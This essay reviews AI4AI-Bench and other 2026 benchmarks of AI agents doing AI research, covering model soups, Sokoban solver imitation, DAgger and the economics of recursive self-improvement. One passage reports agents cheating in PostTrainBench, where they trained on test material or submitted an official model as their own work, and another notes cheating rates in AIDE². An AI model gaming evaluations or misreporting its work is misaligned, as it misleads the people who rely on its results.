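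The fast test setup is more interesting, because memory used to be the obstacle to learning the coefficients. *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original method needed more than 200 gigabytes for 72 models of this kind, so it had to run on the slower main processor. That much fits in the memory of a B300, where a job mentioned in the Sokoban instructions used about 260 gigabytes.

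Li and colleagues had also found a way to do it with much less memory. If θ̄ is the average of all the models and L is the loss, the gradient for the coefficient of model k is

∂L/∂αₖ = ∇L(θ_mix) · (θₖ − θ̄)

The program computes ∇L, the part that takes the most computation, once for the mixed model. Each coefficient then needs only one quick multiplication of ∇L with the weights of its own model, so the program can load a few models at a time and update just their coefficients. This cut memory use to less than a thirteenth and made the search nine times faster. The agent may well have worked out its setup independently, but keeping everything in fast memory is good engineering rather than a new way to combine models.

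The agent also recorded two ideas that failed. Extrapolating past the average along a single direction made accuracy collapse. Negative coefficients may still help in other cases, because Li and colleagues got better results when they let all the coefficients leave the range from 0 to 1. The second idea was to average the models' outputs instead of their weights to predict which mixtures would be good, but this wasn't reliable enough to rank candidates. Wortsman and colleagues had found that the two kinds of averaging tend to do well on the same pairs of models, except when the models were trained with high learning rates.

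The 2,000 proxy images are also a fifth of the 10,000 images in the final test, so a mixture chosen on them has a slight advantage there. If the agent also fitted its coefficients to these images, the 70.20% is a result on its own training data. Chi and colleagues disclose that proxies and final tests overlap in some tasks. Their rule is that an agent must never be able to run the final test, and that rule holds here. The advantage can't be large, since the best mixture in the study reached only 70.1% in the final test.

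### Solving Sokoban by copying a solver

The agents made their largest gains on Sokoban by replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, the method that OpenR1 uses for programming. The submissions that solved every board generate many practice boards, use a program to find the best move at every step, and train the language model to reproduce those moves.

Such a solver is easy to write for small boards. A breadth-first search lists every position the player can reach in one move, then in two, and so on, skipping any it has already seen. When a box first reaches its target, the search has found a shortest solution. On a board with one box and 16 free squares, there are only 16 × 15 = 240 ways to place the player and the box, so the search takes almost no time.

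Training the language model to copy the solver avoids two weaknesses of GRPO. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail, but the solver can supply a correct solution to any solvable board. GRPO also gives every move in an attempt the same credit, while the solver provides the right move for each position.

One agent went further and used DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it to fix the weakness of plain imitation that on-policy distillation also avoids. After its first mistake, a model that has only seen an expert's games may be in a position that no expert would get into, where it is more likely to make another. If the model errs with probability ε per step in the expert's positions, its extra cost over T steps can be as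 high as

T² × ε

With ten moves and a 2% error rate, this bound is 2 mistakes, ten times the 0.2 expected if the moves were independent.

DAgger works as follows:

1. Let the expert play, record its positions and moves, and train the model on them.
2. Let the model play, and record the positions that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right move in each of these positions, and add them all to the data.
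4. Train the model again on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the version that does best in a validation test.

The model now practises on the positions that its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant, the extra cost of the best version is then at most

u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate on the positions collected during training and u is the most that a single wrong move can add to the later cost. If the expert can always recover quickly, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the game, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

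Sokoban has both kinds of mistake. After a step in the wrong direction, the solver can find the moves that lead back, and DAgger adds them to the data, but a push into a corner may leave no winning move to copy. DAgger should therefore help on Sokoban, but the theory doesn't guarantee by how much. Chi and colleagues report that several submissions solved all 512 boards and mention DAgger for only one of them, so plain imitation was apparently enough for the others.

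Ross and colleagues had already trained a player for Super Mario Bros. to copy a near-optimal planning program, which is almost the same setup. Wang and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning achieved little on Sokoban. After training, their model with half a billion weights solved 20.7% of the test boards, and larger models did only slightly better. An agent that remembered these results had a reason to look for another method, but it still had to write the solver and turn the solver's moves into text that the evaluator accepts.

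Of the three rewrites, this one is also the most closely tied to its task, because it works only when a short program can solve the puzzle perfectly. Reinforcement learning is useful mainly where no such program exists, and Wang and colleagues chose Sokoban as a small, controlled setting for studying it. They also trained models to shop on a simulated website, where no simple search gives the right answer to every request. The agents' solution doesn't show how to train a model for that task. The agents made the Sokoban model much better, as the instructions asked, but did not improve GRPO or any other form of reinforcement learning.

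The Sokoban submissions change the loss and the update rule, but they rely mainly on a large set of synthetic examples labelled by a solver. It isn't clear that this counts as algorithm design by Chi and colleagues' own definitions, since their three levels of AI development place the writing of synthetic examples under data. The language model classified only 21 submissions as changing the data, but if the successful Sokoban submissions are among them, this small group has a large effect on the scores.

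### Did the agents design algorithms?

Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one". All three examples fit this conclusion, since a practitioner who knew the literature would probably retrain a pruned model, try a greedy soup, and copy a solver where one is available.

Chi and colleagues were impressed that in each case the agent first built a way to measure the problem. The Sokoban solver showed that a perfect score was possible, the fast test setup made thousands of comparisons practical, and the search for the pruning bug revealed which data the program was actually reading. They say this approach was rare among the 263 submissions. Much of an experienced researcher's work is of this kind, and an agent that works this way might find something new on a problem where the known methods stop helping.

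However, three rewrites are too few to judge all 122. Chi and colleagues don't explain how Claude Opus 5 raised the picture model's aesthetic score to 17.7, or how five submissions exceeded the goal of the unlearning task. These could be known tricks too, such as calculating directly how to change each picture to raise the aesthetic predictor's score. The language model's eight families don't show whether an idea is new, but the team released all the scored submissions, so a specialist in each field could check them for ideas that aren't in the literature.

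The tasks also give agents little reason to be original. An agent has only four hours, and a greedy soup takes minutes to write and is almost certain to beat the plain average. A new way of combining models would take much longer to develop, might fail, and would earn no extra points for being new. A sensible human researcher under the same rules would probably start with the known improvements too.

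## How the results compare with other tests of AI doing AI research

Other tests from 2026 mostly show the same pattern as AI4AI-Bench, with agents relying on known methods when they try to build better AI. The tests differ in what agents can change, from the training data alone to the whole training process, but the agents usually fell short of the best human work. In two reports from autumn 2026, however, newer models often did better than skilled people.

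### Agents choose familiar methods

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into a useful assistant. In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues) tested whether agents can do this work alone. Each agent got a small pretrained model, a test to prepare it for and ten hours on one Nvidia H100, an older processor than the B300. It got no starter code or data, but it could search the web and use any training method. It couldn't train on the test questions or substitute another model. Pairing each of four models with each of seven tests gave 28 tasks.

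The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions, which the models' makers had trained to follow instructions, scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the original models to 18.1%. Agents did beat the official versions on a few narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to write correct function calls 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version, though Google's version also has to do many other things.

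Rank and colleagues then read the training scripts. Every agent used supervised fine-tuning as its main method. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and they always used GRPO after a round of fine-tuning. Agents often wrote several versions of their script, but they mostly changed the data, the formatting and the hyperparameters. This resembles the AI4AI-Bench submissions, over half of which didn't change the learning side. These scripts are weaker evidence, though, because fine-tuning is the sensible first step with a model that can't yet follow instructions.

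The agents also cheated. A language model that checked the runs flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs, and Kimi K2.5 once submitted the official model as its own work. AI4AI-Bench makes some of this cheating harder because it accepts only code and retrains the model.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) asked agents directly for new methods in *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may rewrite one component, such as a loss function, and the result has to work in at least three settings. The agent sees the full code of at least three human methods for the same component, including the strongest that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. In the main experiment, the agent had 20 actions, at most three of which could be tests.

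On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human method for each task averages 42.6 rather than 50, mainly because one method rarely wins on every measure. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, the highest of five models, and beat the human methods in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimization. An agent that picked and copied the best supplied method for each task would have scored about 42.6, so the attempts to invent something did worse on average.

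Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the supplied methods and presented the result as new. Novel components were rare, and agents seldom explained why those components should work. Web search and background reading helped only modestly. The experts' findings are close to Chi and colleagues' conclusion that agents recover a competent default, even though the agents in this test were told to go further.

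### What agents learn from their experiments

An agent could also fall short because it learns too little from each experiment. Meng, Du and colleagues studied this in *RSIBench-Data* (July 2026) by fixing the training algorithm and letting agents change only the training data and a few settings. The agents trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Each run had 16 hours and $500 for training. Three of the four agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which were also tested in AI4AI-Bench. The fourth ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also generated example solutions for all four agents to use as training data.

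Some gains were large. Opus 4.8 raised the share of real software problems that the Qwen model could fix from 12% to 46%, and Sol raised the Qwen model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 30% to 53%. The final model beat the original in 20 of the 24 runs. In AI4AI-Bench, 43% of attempts ended below the baseline, but that baseline is a working training algorithm, which is harder to beat than a model with no post-training.

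Meng and colleagues report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs, and they take this as a sign that agents can learn from feedback. But luck alone could produce that number. The typical run had four or five attempts. If the attempts were independent and of the same average quality, at least one later attempt would beat the first in about 18 of 24 runs.

They also report that of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, 18 ended with a worse one and five equalled it. No attempt can beat the best one, so this result is less bad than it sounds. Some runs look like learning. On AIME, for example, Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%. But overall, these counts don't show that agents steadily improve with feedback.

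Meng and colleagues also let an agent based on Kimi K2.6 train Kimi K2.6. The original model solved 33% of 100 software problems. The agent's first scored version solved 8%, and better training data raised this to 21%. To check whether training itself lowered the score, the agent then trained on a single example of 39 tokens with a negligible learning rate. The resulting model should have been almost identical to the original, but it solved only 22%. With 100 problems, chance could just about explain the gap, or the trained versions may have run under slightly different conditions from the original. So the agent didn't improve the model, though it may not have harmed it.

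In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, agents have far more attempts. An agent edits the training script of a language model with about 50 million weights, the script runs for five minutes, and the agent tries again. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) compared this approach with search programs that contain no language model. Each method was run three times, with 24 hours of training time on one processor per run. The classical programs could adjust only 14 hyperparameters, while the code-editing agent could change anything in the script.

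CMA-ES, one of the classical programs, draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes that distribution after each result. TPE, another classical program, estimates which ranges of settings tend to give good results and samples more from them. The measure is bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts new text better, and all methods started at about 0.991.

| Method | Best result, average of three runs | Spread between runs |
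|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |

Chi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the agent's edits "lose to CMA-ES and TPE". That is true of the Qwen agent, but the Opus agent did slightly better than CMA-ES and practically tied with TPE. The results still support a weaker version of their point, because the freedom to rewrite everything gave the agent no advantage over a program that adjusts 14 settings. In the best method, CMA-ES ran the search and the language model could override its proposal in 30% of trials.

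A larger search has found a better algorithm. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026), Si, Yang and colleagues built a system at Stanford in which a language model proposes ideas in batches and an automatic program writes the code and runs the experiments. In each later batch, the model combines successful ideas or tries something different. The work is also part of a Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026).

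In one of their two tasks, the system had to improve GRPO training for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. Accuracy on a validation set rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the winning recipe, which kept GRPO's comparison with the group's average reward but dropped the probability ratio and its clipping. This left an older, simpler form of reinforcement learning, which Sonnet then tuned carefully. Dropping the ratio and clipping changes the update rule, so it would count as a learning-side change in AI4AI-Bench.

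The system tried 500 ideas on this task for each language model, while the typical Codex agent in AI4AI-Bench ran only 16 evaluations, even at the highest reasoning effort. More experiments might therefore raise the AI4AI-Bench scores, but probably only up to a point. Si and colleagues found that only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit.

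The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised PostTrainBench results by giving the agent's work more structure. One, AutoTrainess, has separate workflows for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares such specialized systems with ordinary coding agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Kimi K3 in Claude Code. AI4AI-Bench tested only ordinary coding agents, so its scores may understate what the same models can do with better tools.

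### Results measured against people

Chi and colleagues point out that their baseline isn't a human attempt and doesn't show how well people would do. RE-Bench, from 2024, did compare agents with human experts, on open-ended machine learning research tasks. Without human attempts at the ten AI4AI-Bench tasks, nobody can say whether an average of 0.166 is better or worse than an experienced researcher would manage in four hours.

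In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight unpublished AI research tasks. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. The score is the computing power the best expert used for experiments divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which means it needed about 43% as much. There were about three experts per task, so the model was compared with the best of a small group.

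METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* in November. Current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. In a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

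| Test | What the agent may change | Time and computing | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, January | The training code | 500 ideas, each with a fixed training time | Best student on a Stanford course | 69.4% against 68.8% |
| Rank and colleagues, March | Data and method | 10 hours, one H100 | Official models | 23.2% against 51.1% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, March | One training script | 24 hours of 5-minute runs, one H200 | Classical search | 0.9770 against 0.9768 (lower is better) |
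| Lyu and colleagues, May | One component | 20 actions, three tests | Best human methods | 36.0 against 42.6 |
| Meng and colleagues, July | Data and a few settings | 16 hours, $500 | The agent's first attempt | Later attempt better in 14 of 24 runs |
| Chi and colleagues, August | The whole training procedure | 4 hours, then a rerun of up to 12, one B300 | Shipped algorithm (0.1) and theoretical optimum (1) | 0.166 on average |
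| Jaffe and Sherburn, October | The choice of experiments | Varies, since computing used is the score | Best expert on each task | 2.3 times as efficient |

The autumn results are compatible with low AI4AI-Bench scores, partly because the models differ. The August study tested Claude Opus 5, and TasteVal's result is for Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, a leading model from three months earlier would have scored about 1.15, roughly level with the best expert.

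The yardsticks probably matter more. The Stanford experiments show how much, because Si and colleagues report human results for both of their tasks. The second task was to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Taking 100% accuracy and zero minutes as the theoretical optima, as AI4AI-Bench might, gives this comparison:

| Task | Starting point | AI search | Best human | Distance covered by AI | Distance covered by human |
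|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 41% | 40% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 45% | 94% |

The AI search came about equally close to the optimum on the two tasks, but it slightly beat the best student on one and was nine times slower than the best human solution on the other. A score that measures only how close an agent comes to the optimum therefore can't show whether it is better than a person. On the AI4AI-Bench scale, the AI's mathematics result would score 0.47 and the best student's would score 0.46. A reader who saw only that the AI scored below half of the maximum might well conclude that it did worse than the student.

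The results also depend on which human work the agents are compared with. In MLS-Bench, agents did worse than the best methods researchers have published. Those methods may have taken months to develop, while each agent was allowed three tests. TasteVal compares a model with individual experts working on the same problem. An agent can beat a good researcher over a short project and still fall short of what the whole field has produced.

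The tasks also differ. In TasteVal the coding agent handles the implementation, while in AI4AI-Bench an agent has to find an idea, write the code and make sure the rerun saves a working model. TasteVal also rewards reaching a good result with few resources. A model can do that by trying standard ideas in a sensible order, without inventing an algorithm. Choosing experiments well should help in AI4AI-Bench too, since four hours allow only a few, so this difference explains less of the contrast than the different standards of comparison do.

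### Is AI4AI-Bench the first of its kind?

Chi and colleagues write that no earlier benchmark isolates algorithm design and that, to their knowledge, AI4AI-Bench is the first to make it the object of evaluation. The main challenge to this claim is MLS-Bench, which Lyu and colleagues published three months earlier. Their paper has a section called "Isolating the algorithmic axis", and their benchmark freezes the evaluation, keeps shared settings such as training length and batch size within fixed ranges, and rejects models with too many trainable weights. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a later paper that tests its own agents on MLS-Bench, also describes the task as proposing and implementing an algorithmic change.

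Chi and colleagues raise two objections to MLS-Bench. One is that its score mixes better algorithms with better execution, which is hard to reconcile with the limits that Lyu and colleagues impose. If anything, the objection applies more to AI4AI-Bench, where an agent can raise its score by training for longer or adding trainable weights. Only the later classification of the code changes separates these gains from algorithmic ones.

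When Lyu and colleagues removed their limit on model size, some agents beat the best human methods simply by submitting larger models. The researchers also let agents edit more of the code, but this didn't help because the agents often made irrelevant changes that lowered their scores.

The other, stronger objection is that MLS-Bench tells the agent which component to improve, so it can't test whether the agent would have found the weak part itself. AI4AI-Bench gives the agent a whole repository and lets it choose what to improve, which shows whether it tries to design a better component when easier options are available. MLS-Bench is still the cleaner test of whether an agent can design one.

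Other parts of the design also have precedents. *FML-bench*, from October 2025, built eight machine learning research tasks on real codebases. Seven months before AI4AI-Bench, Si and colleagues sorted their system's ideas into hyperparameter changes and algorithmic ones, and compared how well each kind did. They studied a search method rather than building a benchmark, so their work doesn't strictly contradict the claim. AI4AI-Bench does seem to be the first to combine an open repository, a clean rerun without the agent and a classification of every submission.

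*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) cites AI4AI-Bench as work that groups code changes into categories and relates them to performance. In a table comparing 14 benchmarks and methods, the paper lists AI4AI-Bench as having this kind of analysis but no test of whether improvements carry over to harder problems or to other tasks.

AI4AI-Bench tests a new algorithm only in the repository where the agent developed it, while MLS-Bench requires at least three settings. The Sokoban submissions to AI4AI-Bench that copy a solver therefore lost no points for being tied to one puzzle. Xu and colleagues let agents improve their own instructions and tools while playing games, and found that the gains did not transfer reliably. With all three methods they tested, practice on one reasoning game helped on a second, but practice on the second made the agents worse at the first. Those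 agents didn't change any training algorithm, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI4AI-Bench.

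## What the results say about recursive self-improvement

Chi and colleagues tested algorithm design because they expect systems and data work to run into limits, while a better algorithm improves every later training run. They conclude that if self-improvement compounds, most of the compounding must come from algorithms.

This argument's premises are only partly true, and they are not enough to establish its conclusion that the low scores show a weakness in the most important part of recursive self-improvement.

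### Systems and data gains last too

Hardware limits how much faster a kernel can get. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast, while some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Systems gains may be smaller than algorithmic ones, but the next agent still benefits from them, because a faster kernel speeds up every later run on the same chips. New chips also bring new kernels to optimize.

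Data is a bigger problem for the argument. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, describes an experiment that trained small language models using combinations of model recipes (the architecture, the optimizer and so on) and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for newer recipes.

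Chi and colleagues could reply that most of the newer collections are better-filtered versions of the same web pages, and filtering can't go on forever. Dwarkesh makes this point too, and adds that the 3.7 figure understates the value of model research, much of which made very large training runs possible rather than making small ones more efficient. Data may therefore not keep contributing more than algorithms, but most of the gain measured in this experiment didn't come from algorithms.

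The gains also overlap. The experiment's yearly figures imply that the newest recipe and the newest data together saved a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 predicted by multiplying their separate effects (12.0 × 3.7). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that changes to the model and its training together saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. AI4AI-Bench tests each new algorithm by itself, so it can't show how much of a gain would remain when combined with other improvements.

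Improving one part of training can also bring only limited gains if another part stays the same. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the computing. If agents make one of them ten times more efficient, total computing falls to 55% of its original level, and no further work on that step can push it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, an acceleration that ends at a bottleneck.

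Finally, the argument leaves out computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Yet growth in computing contributed even more to the models' progress than these algorithmic improvements did. Better models bring in money that pays for more chips, which creates another, slower feedback loop.

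### How strong the loop has to be

A lasting gain isn't enough for acceleration. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find by more than it improves the agent, progress slows down. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, with staff and computing held fixed, as a product:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1

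They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and put the last factor at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 points. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, a gain of seven points roughly triples research effort, which is just enough to sustain the rate of progress.

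They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on how much AI reportedly speeds up engineers. At that rate, tripling efficiency doesn't quite double research effort, so the loop can't yet sustain acceleration. They say the figure has been rising.

The result is sensitive to the return to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. Putting these into the formula lowers the threshold from 15% to between 8% and 13%, so the estimated 9% could be above or below it. This assumes that both papers measure research effort the same way, which is doubtful. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated, returns were in this range and there were no other bottleneck.

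AI4AI-Bench doesn't measure any of the three factors. It records how good a model becomes within a time limit, but the formula depends on how much less computing a new algorithm takes to match the old one. Since the submissions are public, somebody could measure this by rerunning them and noting when each model reaches the baseline.

### The agent stays the same

No agent in AI4AI-Bench benefits from its own work, because the test has only one round and a model that plays Sokoban perfectly can't help write training code.

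*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that automates more of the self-improvement process. It rewrites the code of a research agent and tests the new version on AI research tasks. If the new version does better on hidden data, the system keeps it as the starting point for the next rewrite. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection tests. It also cheated less on a separate set of tasks (32% of the time, down from 55%), although the system hadn't selected for this.

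Even this loop isn't fully closed, because the language models stayed the same throughout, and so did the agent that proposed the rewrites in the main run. When Srikanth and colleagues let an improved agent do the rewriting, it found further improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was better at this than the engineers' agent. They showed that repeated improvements can add up, which AI4AI-Bench doesn't test. They didn't show that the improvements come faster over time.

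### From small models to large ones

Self-improvement requires a new algorithm to work on the models that run the agents. The largest language models in AI4AI-Bench have about 7 billion weights. In a twelve-hour rerun, a B300 can do at most roughly 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, about a hundredth of the training compute that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent 2023.

Their experiments suggest that the benefit of some algorithmic changes depends heavily on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computing than the older LSTM design to reach a modest quality, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. By extrapolation, switching from the LSTM to an early form of the transformer would cut the computing needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 computing budgets. This switch and a better balance between model size and amount of data account for 88% of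 the total gain they reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most other changes they tested gave small gains that were about the same at every size.

Estimates of yearly progress therefore depend on the scale at which researchers measure it:

| Estimate | Period | Computing needed falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
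| Gundlach and colleagues, small budgets | 2012–2023 | at most 1.5 |
| Dwarkesh, small budgets, recipes and data | 2019–2025 | 1.6 |

All of these are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

For AI4AI-Bench, this means a modest improvement found on a small model may well carry over to a large one. The greater danger is that an agent with one processor and four hours discards an idea that would help only at scale. But Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million weights, so their figures for large compute budgets are long extrapolations. They also studied pretraining, while most of the benchmark's tasks are fine-tuning.

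Some fine-tuning algorithms have clearly worked on models much larger than the ones they were introduced with. DeepSeek introduced GRPO with a 7-billion-weight model and later used it to train R1, which has 671 billion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that learning algorithms transfer well even where trained networks don't. For instance, AlphaZero's method can learn both chess and Go, though a network trained on one can't play the other. Forethought makes an exception for algorithms that look highly specialized, and the Sokoban submissions that copy a puzzle solver are a good example.

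### Would a shortage of computing stop the loop?

Automated researchers could multiply much faster than the chips they need for experiments. Whether the resulting shortage of computing would stop a self-improvement loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more research labour can make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, progress eventually stalls however many agents there are, unless new ideas are already getting easier to find.

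Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the staff and computing of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate is 2.58 if research needs computing in general, which would mean a shortage of computing wouldn't stop the loop. But it is about zero if research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models, and then a shortage would stop the loop. The same data give both estimates because computing became much cheaper per operation relative to wages, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive as models grew.

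Whitfill and Wu also had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that computing for research was always a third of computing for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about how AI companies divide their computing.

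The scale results strengthen the case for a computing bottleneck. Forethought expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, though it concedes that a shortage of computing could. If algorithms improved only half as fast without growth in training budgets, the return to research would also halve, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.6 to 0.95, and progress would slow down even with full automation.

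Chan and colleagues note, however, that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that more research might improve these predictions. They call the evidence mixed. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed only 43% as much computing for experiments as the best expert, which also suggests that good judgment can replace some experiments. But running the agents uses computing power too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

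The dispute is largely about whether small-scale experiments predict what works on frontier models. AI4AI-Bench could provide some evidence if someone reran its best submissions on much larger models.

### Training agents on these tasks

Chi and colleagues also want to use tasks like these to train agents by reinforcement learning, with the normalized score as the reward. If the reward only recorded whether a submission beat the baseline, agents would often learn nothing from it. On OpenR1, for instance, only 2 of 29 attempts beat the baseline, so most groups of attempts would contain no success to learn from.

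The normalized score avoids this problem, but training on it could reinforce lucky attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts that score 0.097, 0.098, 0.099 and 0.100 would get advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, even though chance could easily explain the differences. The score also doesn't reward originality, so an agent would learn to apply known methods more reliably before it learned to invent new ones.

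The compute required is another obstacle. One attempt takes up to 16 hours on a B300, so a group of 16 attempts at a single task could take 256 processor-hours. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that self-improvement might fizzle out because good feedback and evaluation can't grow fast enough, and these long runs are a small example of that problem. The benchmark also has only ten tasks, which is very few to train on.

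*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the company Frontis.AI, applies such training to many more tasks, each of which takes less compute. The team built 5,758 machine learning tasks that a program can run and score, mostly from the competition site Kaggle. They used these to train a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to draft, improve, debug and combine solutions. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of Kaggle competitions, the share of attempts that earned a medal rose from 39.4% to 60.6% with the same search software, and to 71.2% with a stronger version of it. On a scientific benchmark, the trained model matched the best known result on 70% of tasks, up from 50%.

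This training changed the agent's own weights, which AI4AI-Bench doesn't do. But people designed the training, and the improved model didn't train a successor. *Frontis-MA1* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a sustained loop in which each upgraded system improves the process that produces the next one, and describes its own method as a step towards that. The skill involved also differs from the one AI4AI-Bench tests. Chi and colleagues argue that Kaggle tasks mainly reward preparing data and combining models, and leave the learning algorithm unchanged.

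### What training does to later scores

If developers train agents on the ten AI4AI-Bench tasks, the scores will no longer measure the same thing. With the final metric as the training reward, an agent would in effect test its ideas on that metric in every attempt, which the rules are meant to prevent. It could also learn what works on these particular repositories.

Publishing the submissions creates a similar problem even without such training, because newer models may have read them. An agent that reproduced the best published submission for each task would average about 0.34, compared with 0.288 for the best configuration in August. A later agent could therefore score up to about 0.34 entirely from memory.

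The Frontis-MA1 team dealt with this by removing from its training tasks any competitions that overlap with MLE-Bench. Developers who train on AI4AI-Bench would likewise need to test their agents on other repositories, preferably ones for which nobody has published an improved algorithm.
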